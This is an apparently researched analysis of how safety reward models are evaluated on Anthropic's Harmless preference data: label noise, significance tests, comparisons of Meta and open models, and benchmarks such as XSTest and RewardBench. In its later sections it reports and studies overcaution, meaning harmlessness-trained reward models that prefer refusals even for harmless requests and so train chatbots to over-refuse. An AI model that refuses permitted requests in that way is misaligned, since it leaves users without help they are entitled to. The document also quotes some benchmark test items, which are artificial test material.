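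But the results aren't independent, because both models faced the same pairs. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no information about which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other pairs. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the usual 5% level. The outcome depends on how often exactly one model is right.

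| Only A right | Only B right | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 98 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| 306 | 271 | 1.46 | 0.15 |

Both rows are consistent with the same two accuracies. A's lead of 35 pairs is unlikely to be chance in the first row, where the models rank 90% of the pairs the same way, but it could easily be chance in the second, where they do so for only 75%. Published accuracies aren't enough to run the test, so developers who want others to compare models properly have to release their scores for each pair.

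### What wrong labels do to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that its label is wrong with probability e. Suppose also that the model ranks a pair correctly with probability a, regardless of whether its label is wrong. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If, for example, a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and 20% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%. A perfect model would score only 80%.

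Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference in accuracy between two models to 1 − 2e times the true difference. With 20% wrong labels, an improvement from 90% to 95% in true accuracy raises measured accuracy from 74% to 77%. Rearranging the formula gives true accuracy in terms of measured accuracy.

| Share of wrong labels | Measured accuracy of a perfect model | True accuracy of a model measured at 72.5% |
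|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 78.1% |
| 15% | 85% | 82.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 95.0% |

A measured accuracy of 72.5% could thus come from a mediocre model or an excellent one, depending on a quantity that nobody knows precisely.

The assumptions are also too simple. Annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, and so do models. If 40% of pairs are so close that their labels are coin flips, and the other 60% have perfect labels, the overall label error rate is still 20%. A model that gets every clear pair right and 75% of the close ones still has a true accuracy of 90%, but its measured accuracy is now 80%, because it scores 100% on the clear pairs and 50% on the close ones.

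Systematic mistakes could raise measured accuracy above 1 − e. If the annotators consistently mistook a polite tone for harmlessness, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to do the same and would match many of the wrong labels in the test set. Some pairs may also have no right answer, for instance when two replies are harmful in different ways, so it makes little sense to call their labels wrong.

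### How many labels are wrong

Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 pairs and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would mislabel about 25% of pairs, since 0.75² + 0.25² is roughly 0.63. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would mislabel about 37%.

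This sample is small, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and it mixes helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so a model trained on noisy labels can apparently agree with a careful judge more often than the labels do.

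Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to look for labeling mistakes in HH-RLHF. They trained ten models on the dataset, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had trained on those labels.

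They then sorted the validation pairs by average score difference and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest differences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair near zero, someone wants help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind. In a pair with a very high difference, one reply refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other provides it.

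GPT-4's agreement with the ten models is evidence that many of the suspect labels are mistakes. It isn't proof, because GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, that the crowdworkers didn't have.

Two other papers found signs of heavy label noise. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, the highest share among three datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment that swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of pairs. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF began predicting about 50% for every pair at a lower share of swapped pairs than models trained on most of the other datasets. The HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with, but the dataset also has more pairs of similar responses, which would have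 much the same effect.

Automatic error detectors give less relevant estimates. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, flagged 15.11% of the labels in Anthropic Harmless, the highest rate among 11 datasets, which averaged 6.16%. Their algorithm converts each text to a list of numbers, finds the most similar texts, and flags the text's label if it conflicts with theirs. People didn't fully check the results.

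The algorithm also treats "chosen" as meaning "harmless". In one example, the assistant gives advice on drugging someone in a bar, and the algorithm changes the label from harmless to harmful. The new label describes the dialogue correctly, but it doesn't show that the worker ranked the pair wrongly, since the other reply may have been worse. The 15% figure therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for measured accuracy.

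The same problem affects a much higher estimate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the detection tool Cleanlab on five datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

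The tool checks each response's label separately. In the first three datasets, annotators or language models rated individual responses, so each response has its own label. HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons, so a single response has no correct label to recover, which probably explains most of the gap. Several reward models exceed 70% accuracy on Anthropic Harmless, but even a perfect model would get only 61% if 39% of the preferences were random mistakes.

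The pairwise estimates of label error are near 25%, but they cover helpfulness and harmlessness together. If that rate holds for the harmlessness pairs alone and the errors are mostly random, accuracies in the low 70s are already close to the 75% ceiling.

The best way to find out whether the labels or the models are at fault would be to have several people relabel a few hundred test pairs. Using reward models to clean the test set is riskier. Suppose a model has a measured accuracy of 72.5%, and most of its disagreements with the labels are on the 25% of pairs where similar models also disagree with the labels. Deleting those pairs could push its accuracy above 90%, even if the labels were right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues released a validation set cleaned by GPT-4. This avoids the circularity, but accuracy on that set measures agreement with GPT-4 instead of with people.

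### Training on noisy labels

Random label errors are less harmful in training data than in test data. Like a 70/30 split among annotators, they shrink the gap between the two responses' scores but don't change which response scores higher. This fits the result in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that accuracy was fairly robust to swapped labels on every dataset.

Errors that a model can memorise are more harmful. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs by their ten-model average, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two reached about 50% accuracy. Swapping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. Training only on the pairs with the highest averages didn't give the best results, because the loss quickly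 fell to zero and the model learned only surface patterns.

For doubtful pairs, Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest label smoothing, which works like the target probabilities that Cohere used for *Command A*. Giving the reversed label a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to setting a target of 0.9, so the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores 2.2 points higher than the rejected one.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines data cleaning as either removing suspect pairs or correcting their labels. SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, removes suspect examples during training. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. One set contains the labelled responses and the other the model's current predictions. The cost of matching response i with the prediction for response j is

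C = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z is a fixed numerical representation of the text, r_i is the label, r̂_j is the prediction and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. When a label contradicts the predictions for all similar texts, every match is expensive. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves the most expensive examples out of the update. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise.

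To test the method, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and left the test labels unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method. Matching all the data instead of leaving some examples out gave an error of 0.072, so leaving examples out accounts for much of the gain. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward models were also somewhat safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 72.7% to 74.5% for one chatbot and from 95.3% to 96.5% for another.

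These results don't show that SelectiveRM would work on Anthropic Harmless. The experiments added artificial errors to labels for single responses, in datasets that had little noise of their own. With Cleanlab's estimate for HH-RLHF, the method would leave out 39% of the responses, many of them correctly labelled for the pair they came from. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar texts than wrong ones are, an assumption that systematic errors would violate.

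Much of the same group followed this with a method that uses a small set of trusted labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate how likely each response's label is to be wrong, then correct the loss accordingly. The idea is easiest to see for pairs. If ℓ(d) is the binary ranking loss for a score difference d, and e is the probability of a wrong label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) · ℓ(d) − e · ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

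This loss, averaged over right and wrong labels, equals the loss on correct labels. But for a single pair it falls without limit as the gap grows, so a developer who uses it has to stop training before the model memorises the data.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest, with error rates that varied by response. The mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.086 with ordinary training, 0.057 with SelectiveRM and 0.049 with CleanRM. CleanRM works on single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave extending it to pairs for future work. For Anthropic Harmless, 5% would be about 2,100 pairs, which a small team could label carefully.

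### Accuracy by preference strength

Even with perfect labels, an average would not show how a model's accuracy differs between clear and close pairs. Touvron and colleagues grouped the pairs in Meta's own safety test set by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response, and measured the accuracy of Meta's two reward models on each group.

| Annotator's rating | Safety model (%) | Helpfulness model (%) |
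|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |

The safety model is wrong on fewer than 6% of the clearest pairs, but its average accuracy is only 64.5% because most of the test pairs are close. For the figures to be consistent, at least 56% of the pairs must have one of the two weakest ratings, and at most 24% can have the strongest.

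The average also depends on how many pairs have each preference rating. If 40% of the pairs had the strongest rating and 30%, 20% and 10% had the successively weaker ones, the same safety model would score 79%. With those shares reversed, it would score 67%. Comparing an accuracy of 64.5% on Meta's data with one of 72.5% on Anthropic's therefore doesn't show which model is better.

Averages can also understate differences between models. The safety model is only 1.7 points more accurate than the helpfulness model overall, but on the clearest pairs, where mistakes are least excusable, its error rate is 4.4 points lower (5.7% against 10.1%). Touvron and colleagues note that annotators agree more often on these pairs, so the labels are more reliable.

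Nobody can repeat this breakdown on Anthropic Harmless, because the public data have no strength ratings, but other breakdowns are possible. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn of a conversation and about equally accurate on later turns. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold, partly because good responses are harder to tell apart. They also grouped pairs by score difference and compared the accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. For models trained on helpfulness data alone, accuracy matched the prediction very well. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, ranking more pairs correctly than their score differences implied.

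## Comparing open safety reward models with Meta's Llama 2 models

Meta never released its two Llama 2 reward models, but in July 2023 Touvron and colleagues published the models' accuracy on Anthropic Harmless, along with results for two open models. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues compared their own safety reward model with those figures. The table adds the GPT-2 large model from Hugging Face and six models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained in 2026 on only the harmless part of HH-RLHF. "RM" stands for reward model.

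| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 3 billion | 34.2 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Open Assistant | 435 million | 68.4 | Touvron and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 70.3 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
| SmolLM2 135M | 135 million | 70.6 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
| Meta Helpfulness RM | Not stated | 71.0 | Touvron and colleagues |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 72.0 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
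| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 72.1 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
| SmolLM2 360M | 360 million | 72.3 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 7 billion | 72.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 73.7 | Hugging Face |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 73.8 | Tanwar and Atanasova |
| Meta Safety RM | Not stated | 74.7 | Touvron and colleagues |

Nobody has run all of these models on the same pairs with the same code. Tanwar and Atanasova averaged their figures over three training runs. In each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported that accuracy, which probably inflates their figures slightly.

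Figures for the whole of HH-RLHF don't belong in this table, although they are easily mistaken for Anthropic Harmless figures. Oprea and Bâra trained two of these models further on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, then tested them on the full test data, most of which is about helpfulness. Open Assistant got 72% and the GPT-2 large harmlessness model got 62%, but on Anthropic Harmless the GPT-2 model is ahead by 5 points.

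### Why SteamSHP-XL does worse than guessing

SteamSHP-XL agrees with Anthropic's crowdworkers on only 34.2% of roughly 2,300 pairs. That is about 15 standard errors below 50%, too far to be due to chance. The model has learned something that predicts the labels fairly well, but in reverse. Flipping the sign of its scores would raise its accuracy to 65.8%, not far behind Open Assistant.

SteamSHP-XL was trained mainly on Reddit threads to predict which of two answers people found more useful. If someone asks how to break into a house, the more useful answer is usually the one that explains how, which the crowdworkers would mark as more harmful. Many chosen replies are harmless only because the assistant failed to answer properly, and a model trained to predict usefulness will also give these low scores.

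*RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the public benchmark of that name, provides independent evidence for this explanation. SteamSHP-XL scored 85.5% in the benchmark's chat category, where the better answer is the more helpful one, and 29.0% in the safety category. Two models from the Safe RLHF project allow a cleaner comparison because the same developers trained them on different judgements of the same kind of responses. The helpfulness model scored 81.8% on chat and 29.4% on safety, while the cost model scored 61.7% on chat and 81.8% on safety.

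Tanwar and Atanasova show the same reversal under controlled conditions. They used 100 pairs, each comparing a refusal of a dangerous request with an answer to it. On average, their helpfulness-only models scored the refusal higher in 0.2% of pairs, and their harmlessness-only models did so in 95.8%.

### How the Meta models do on other test sets

Touvron and colleagues tested the four models on six sets of preference pairs.

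| Test set, accuracy (%) | Meta Safety RM | Meta Helpfulness RM | Open Assistant | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 | 68.4 | 34.2 |
| Meta Safety | 64.5 | 62.8 | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| Meta Helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | 75.5 | 71.7 | 54.7 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit answers) | 65.2 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 75.7 |

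The Meta Helpfulness RM gets 71.0% on Anthropic Harmless, so it avoids the reversed harmlessness judgements that training on helpfulness may have caused in SteamSHP-XL. It does better because it wasn't trained on helpfulness alone. Touvron and colleagues combined all of Meta's helpfulness pairs with an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety pairs and from public datasets. Anthropic Harmless is one of the public datasets they list, so the helpfulness model had probably seen some of that dataset's training pairs.

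The Meta Safety RM was trained on a much narrower mix of data, only 10% of it about helpfulness, and is correspondingly more specialised. It scores 16.6 points lower than the helpfulness model on Anthropic Helpful, where it does only a little better than guessing, and 3.7 points higher on Anthropic Harmless. On these tests, a developer who could keep only one of the two would lose far less accuracy by keeping the helpfulness model.

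Even so, the safety model doesn't fall below 50% on helpfulness. The helpfulness pairs that make up 10% of its training data must help, and so must the many pairs in Meta's safety data in which both responses were safe, since annotators had to choose between those on other grounds. These safe pairs probably also explain why SteamSHP-XL does less badly on Meta Safety than on Anthropic Harmless, because annotators often preferred the more useful of two safe responses.

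Open Assistant is a general-purpose reward model from a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. Pant (2025) notes in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* that its training data included HH-RLHF, and chose it to score both safety and helpfulness for that reason. It does about equally well on the two Anthropic sets (68.4% and 67.7%), but on Meta Safety it is only 3.4 points better than guessing. The replies in Meta Safety come from newer chatbots and are much longer, and in most pairs the two replies are close in quality.

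GPT-4 has no result on Anthropic Harmless. On Meta Safety it scored 58.1%, above both open models and 6.4 points below the Meta Safety RM. But Touvron and colleagues asked it only to "choose the best answer", without mentioning safety. The Meta Safety RM was also trained on labels from the same annotators as the test set, so the gap is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 could judge safety if asked to.

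### Whether matching data count for more than size

The GPT-2 large model on Hugging Face has 774 million parameters and comes from an early generation of language models that were poor at conversation. Its accuracy of 73.7% is one percentage point below the Meta Safety RM's. Touvron and colleagues don't state the size of the model behind their published figure, but they trained reward models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training on matching data, meaning pairs from the same workers and chatbot as the test pairs, probably matters more here than size.

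Several comparisons in the tables support this. SteamSHP-XL has about 24 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but does far worse, because its training data conflict with the Harmless labels. GPT-2 medium, trained only on Anthropic Harmless, scores 3.6 points higher than Open Assistant, which is of similar size. The two Meta models started from the same family of chatbots and differ mainly in their data. Their scores differ by 3.7 points, or about 2.8 standard errors if the results are treated as independent.

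Model size does affect accuracy, though. Tanwar and Atanasova trained every model on the same harmlessness pairs, so their results isolate the effect of size better than any comparison between developers. Accuracy rose from 70.6% with the smallest SmolLM2 to 73.8% with the largest, which is nearly 13 times the size. In the GPT-2 family, accuracy rose by 1.8 points between small and medium and then stayed flat. The SmolLM2 gain of about 3 points is modest, and roughly what a better choice of data achieved in the comparisons above.

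The age of the starting model hardly affected accuracy. SmolLM2 is about five years newer than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text, but at similar sizes its models were only 0.3 points more accurate (70.6% against 70.3%, and 72.3% against 72.0%). Five years of progress in language modelling should produce a larger gain on a test of understanding harm.

That suggests wrong labels could also explain the narrow range of scores, by capping accuracy at around 75%. If so, a 70-billion-parameter model could be much better than GPT-2 at recognising harmful replies and still score only a point or two higher. The evidence shows that a small model trained on matching data can do well on Anthropic Harmless, but not that it judges safety as well as a large one.

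Size also seems to matter more when the training data contain conflicting preferences. Tanwar and Atanasova trained mixed models on both parts of HH-RLHF and tested them on both. The comparable figure for the specialists, each trained on one part, is the average of their accuracies on their own parts, weighted by each part's share of the test data.

| Starting model | Specialists, weighted average (%) | One mixed model (%) | Cost of mixing (points) |
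|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.4 | 64.4 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.6 | 68.5 | 4.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.3 | 73.2 | 1.1 |

The largest model loses little accuracy from learning both tasks, while the smallest loses most of its advantage over a model that is right 60% of the time. This may explain why the Meta Safety RM did so well on Anthropic Harmless even though those pairs were a small part of its training. If half of Meta's own pairs were about safety, for example, Anthropic Harmless would have made up only about 5% of the mix. A very small model might need to train on those pairs alone.

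### Is Zhang and colleagues' model comparable to Meta's?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their safety reward model "performs comparably to Meta's Safety RM", based on the difference between accuracies of 72.5% and 74.7%. This would be useful because most of their training data is publicly available, while Meta's is available only within Meta.

They measured only the first of these numbers and took the other four, including those for SteamSHP-XL and Open Assistant, from the Llama 2 paper. They couldn't run the Meta models because the weights aren't public. But they could have run either of the two open models to check whether their test reproduced Meta's results.

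It is unclear whether the two teams used the same test pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained on nearly all of the public training split, but Touvron and colleagues' count of 43,966 pairs seems to cover both the public training and test splits. They may have held out the public test split, or they may have pooled the two splits and drawn their own test set. If they pooled them, the two teams' accuracies come from different pairs. Meta's accuracy could also be too high in that case if pairs from the same conversation ended up in both its training and test sets.

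If both teams used the public test split, which has about 2,300 pairs, the gap of 2.2 points is 1.7 standard errors when the two results are treated as independent (p = 0.09), so it falls short of the usual threshold for significance. This is weak support for "comparable", because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The 95% confidence interval for Meta's lead runs from −0.3 to 4.7 points, so the two models could be equally good, or the gap could be larger than the one between Open Assistant and the model from Zhang and colleagues.

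Treating the results as independent probably makes the evidence for Meta's lead look weaker than it is. Independence implies that exactly one of the two models is right on 39% of the pairs. Both models trained on the Anthropic pairs and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true share is probably lower. If it were below about 29%, the 2.2-point gap would be significant at the 5% level.

Wrong labels also make the gap look smaller. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, measured accuracies of 72.5% and 74.7% correspond to true accuracies of 87.5% and 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues' model would then make about 40% more real mistakes than Meta's, so it would be hard to call the two models comparable.

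However, differences of this size can arise even when the data and model size are the same. The table has two entries for GPT-2 large trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, with accuracies of 73.7% and 72.1%. The two teams started from the same model and used essentially the same pairs, so the 1.6-point difference must come from training settings, formatting or the choice of test pairs. These could also account for much of the 2.2-point difference between Zhang and colleagues' model and Meta's.

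Zhang and colleagues' model is in the same range as Meta's on this test and probably a little worse. The same is true of the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, which makes the result less impressive than it first appears. A model can reach 72.5% on Anthropic Harmless with fewer than 7 billion parameters and no data other than Anthropic's.

### Did Meta's safety model train on a million comparisons?

Zhang and colleagues say that the Meta Safety RM was trained on about a million comparisons that Meta annotated internally. If their own model had come close to Meta's with a ninth of the data, all of it from public sources or open chatbots, that would be a strong argument for their approach.

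Meta's safety reward model may have been trained on a million pairs, but the Llama 2 paper doesn't establish this. Touvron and colleagues describe a collection of "over 1 million binary comparisons" (1,418,091 exactly), but this total covers both safety and helpfulness, and they don't say how many pairs belong to each. For the safety model's training mix to reach a million pairs, about 856,000 of them would have to be Meta's safety pairs, or 60% of everything Meta collected.

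The description also omits that Meta's safety model, like Zhang and colleagues', was trained on Anthropic Harmless, the data that matter most for this comparison because they most resemble the test. Contrasting a private dataset with a public one is therefore misleading here. Meta mainly added an unknown number of its own pairs to these data, while Zhang and colleagues added 71,200 single-turn pairs.

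Neither addition seems to have helped much on Anthropic Harmless. SmolLM2 1.7B, trained on no other preference data, scored 1.3 points higher than Zhang and colleagues' model and 0.9 points lower than Meta's. Both teams added the other pairs because they wanted to score replies from newer chatbots, and this test can't show whether those pairs were worth collecting.

### What a fair comparison would require

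Comparing the models first requires a common test set. Developers should score the public test split, list any pairs they drop, and publish the scores for both responses in each pair so others can run a paired statistical test. Meta could still do this for its 2023 models without releasing their weights.

An outside developer can run Open Assistant on the same pairs and check whether the result is near Meta's 68.4%. One published figure suggests that Meta's testing was roughly in line with other people's. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), a paper on the risks of generating many candidate answers, reports 69.25% accuracy for the Open Assistant model on HH-RLHF validation data. Meta's results for the helpful and harmless parts combine to about 67.9%. The difference could come from the choice of pairs, the formatting or the version of the model. Because it is more than half the gap that Zhang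 and colleagues were trying to interpret, a developer should run this check before making any claim about a 2-point gap.

The developer should also decide in advance how small a gap counts as comparable. If the limit is one point, the public test split is too small. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of the pairs. The 95% confidence interval for their difference in accuracy would be about ±1.8 points, and narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 7,700 pairs, more than three times as many as the split contains. Adding carefully labeled pairs would be more useful than adding pairs labeled by the original workers, because fewer wrong labels would make real differences easier to detect.

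Each model also needs several training runs. Tanwar and Atanasova's three runs per model typically differed by less than a point, which is still a large part of a 2-point gap. The Meta models and Zhang and colleagues' model each have only one published result.

Comparing Zhang and colleagues' model with Meta's can show which is more accurate but not why, because the two differ in their data, their starting models (a plain language model and a trained chatbot, respectively) and probably their size. Testing whether public data can replace Meta's would require training the same starting model on each dataset with the same settings, and only Meta has the data to do that.

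Anyone can run the other half of the experiment by training Llama-2-7B on the Anthropic pairs alone, and then again with Zhang and colleagues' additional pairs included. Testing both versions on Anthropic Harmless and on newly labelled replies from current chatbots would show what the recipe contributes. The additional pairs are most likely to make a difference on the chatbot replies.

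## Testing for indiscriminate refusal and unfamiliar prompts

A safety reward model can do well on Anthropic Harmless by scoring refusals above answers whatever the request. The crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful responses with almost every prompt, so the test rarely penalises this. But a chatbot trained with such a model could learn over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. To detect this, a developer needs some prompts that call for a refusal and others that sound alarming but call for an answer.

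XSTest, a 2023 collection of prompts, contains both harmless and harmful requests. A typical harmless prompt asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. To test a reward model, researchers pair each prompt with a refusal and an answer, then check whether the model scores the refusal higher for harmful prompts and the answer higher for harmless ones.

### What training on harmlessness alone produces

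Tanwar and Atanasova ran this test on their 54 reward models. The table shows the average accuracy for each kind of training data.

| Training data | Refusal required (%) | Answer required (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless part of HH-RLHF | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpful part | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Both parts | 86.1 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on held-out Anthropic Harmless pairs did not reveal that the harmlessness-only models favored refusals even when a prompt called for an answer. SmolLM2 1.7B, the most accurate of them on those pairs, scored the answer higher only 4.4% of the time on such prompts. The smallest SmolLM2 did so 8.3% of the time, so using a larger model didn't help.

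These models hardly distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. They scored the refusal higher than the answer for 98.7% of the dangerous requests and 94.2% of the harmless ones. The helpfulness-only models scored the answer higher for 88.5% of the dangerous requests and 91.4% of the harmless ones.

The harmlessness-only models also did badly on ordinary requests. In a set of 100 test pairs comparing responses from GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker chatbot, they scored the better response higher only 17.8% of the time. They did better on pairs in which the worse response answers a similar but different question, where they were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 23.5% for the helpfulness-only models.

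Tanwar and Atanasova take the second result as evidence that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to superficially helpful responses. A simpler explanation is that the model prefers whichever response looks less helpful. This preference would produce both results, because the response that looks less helpful is usually the worse one in the first set and may often be the better one in the second.

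### What joint training fixes

Training on both parts of HH-RLHF gave more balanced models, but they did poorly on dangerous requests, which are among those where refusal matters most. They scored the refusal higher in 87.0% of pairs with offensive requests but only 41.6% of pairs with dangerous ones, where they usually scored the dangerous answer higher.

The smallest jointly trained SmolLM2 preferred the refusal in 15.3% of the dangerous pairs, compared with 69.0% for the largest. On XSTest prompts that call for an answer, accuracy barely changed with size (66.1% and 68.1%).

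To find out why the two objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons most active on each kind of data. They set the top 10% to zero in the harmlessness-only models. Accuracy on XSTest prompts that call for refusal fell by 27 points, and accuracy on those that call for an answer rose by 27. This is consistent with these neurons producing the preference for refusals, but both accuracies also moved towards 50%, as they would if zeroing the neurons had simply damaged the model. Zeroing them had little effect on GPT-2 large.

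The neurons associated with helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. In the jointly trained models, zeroing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing neurons associated with only one objective lowered accuracy by about a point at most.

The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from the specialised models into the jointly trained ones. Copying from the helpful model and copying from the harmless model tended to change accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but there was almost no pattern on helpfulness tasks. These results suggest that the two objectives compete for the same neurons, with stronger evidence for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

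All 54 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models. The improvement with size suggests a large model trained on both parts could handle both kinds of prompt far better. There is less reason to expect this of a large model trained on harmlessness alone, because its training pairs contain little evidence that answering is ever better.

### What a RewardBench safety score hides

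The safety category of *RewardBench* has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the right choice is a refusal: 100 with dangerous requests, 100 with offensive ones, 136 from a collection called Do Not Answer, and 154 from XSTest. In the other 250, also from XSTest, the right choice is an answer. By these numbers, a model that always prefers the refusal should score 66%.

However, the published safety scores don't match these numbers. The paper gives results on each subset for eight models, and these results reproduce all eight overall scores only if the sizes of the two XSTest subsets are swapped. Answer-required pairs then have 21% of the weight instead of 34%, and a model that always prefers the refusal scores 79%.

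The table shows the effect. For the models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained, both overall scores are calculated here from the average results on each subset. The rest of the table uses the results in *RewardBench*, with the last column recalculated.

| Model | XSTest, refusal required (%) | XSTest, answer required (%) | Safety score, published weights | Safety score, actual numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
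| ArmoRM (8B) | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| StableLM 2 Chat (12B) | 91.6 | 56.8 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| *Always prefers the refusal* | 100.0 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 66.2 |
| Harmlessness-only models | 98.7 | 5.8 | 77.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat (14B) | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| Jointly trained models | 86.1 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 66.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |
| Helpfulness-only models | 11.5 | 91.4 | 27.5 | 37.9 |

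Under the published weighting, the harmlessness-only models get higher safety scores than Qwen1.5 Chat. They also score higher than the jointly trained models under either weighting, so a developer who chose between these two types by safety score alone would pick a model that almost always prefers a refusal to an answer.

*RewardBench* warns about this and sorts models into three groups: those that handle both kinds of prompt well, such as ArmoRM; those that lean towards refusing everything, such as Qwen1.5 Chat; and those that lean towards answering everything, such as UltraRM. The results on each subset are much more informative than the overall score.

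Always preferring the refusal would score 79.2%, which makes the overall scores of two open models from earlier comparisons less impressive. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 81.8%, which it could have reached by getting every refusal-required pair right and only one in eight of the answer-required pairs. Open Assistant's small reward model scored 75.1%, below the score for constant refusal. These overall scores are not enough to tell whether either model prefers refusals indiscriminately.

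### How the newer benchmarks build their tests

Malik and colleagues built the 450 safety items in RewardBench 2 from an existing collection of requests that a chatbot should decline. Each item has one response that declines and three that comply, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one item, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right choice is a refusal that mentions infections and scarring.

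Most recent chatbots declined these requests, so the researchers had trouble collecting enough bad responses. They added responses from deliberately unsafe models and used special instructions to get other models to comply. They checked every item by hand and left out categories where people disagree about what a chatbot should do.

The safety items can't detect over-refusal, although Malik and colleagues describe them as testing whether a model correctly complies or refuses. Each item has exactly one response that declines, so a model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. The items are still a harder test than RewardBench of whether a model overrates harmful answers.

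In the June 2025 paper, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model had the highest safety score, 96.9%, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 96.7%. General chatbots acting as judges scored lower, with 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their providers' content filters may have interfered with some requests. The small models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained averaged 69.7% after harmlessness-only training, 33.4% after joint training and 11.1% after helpfulness-only training. Here too, the models that almost always prefer refusals score well above the more balanced ones.

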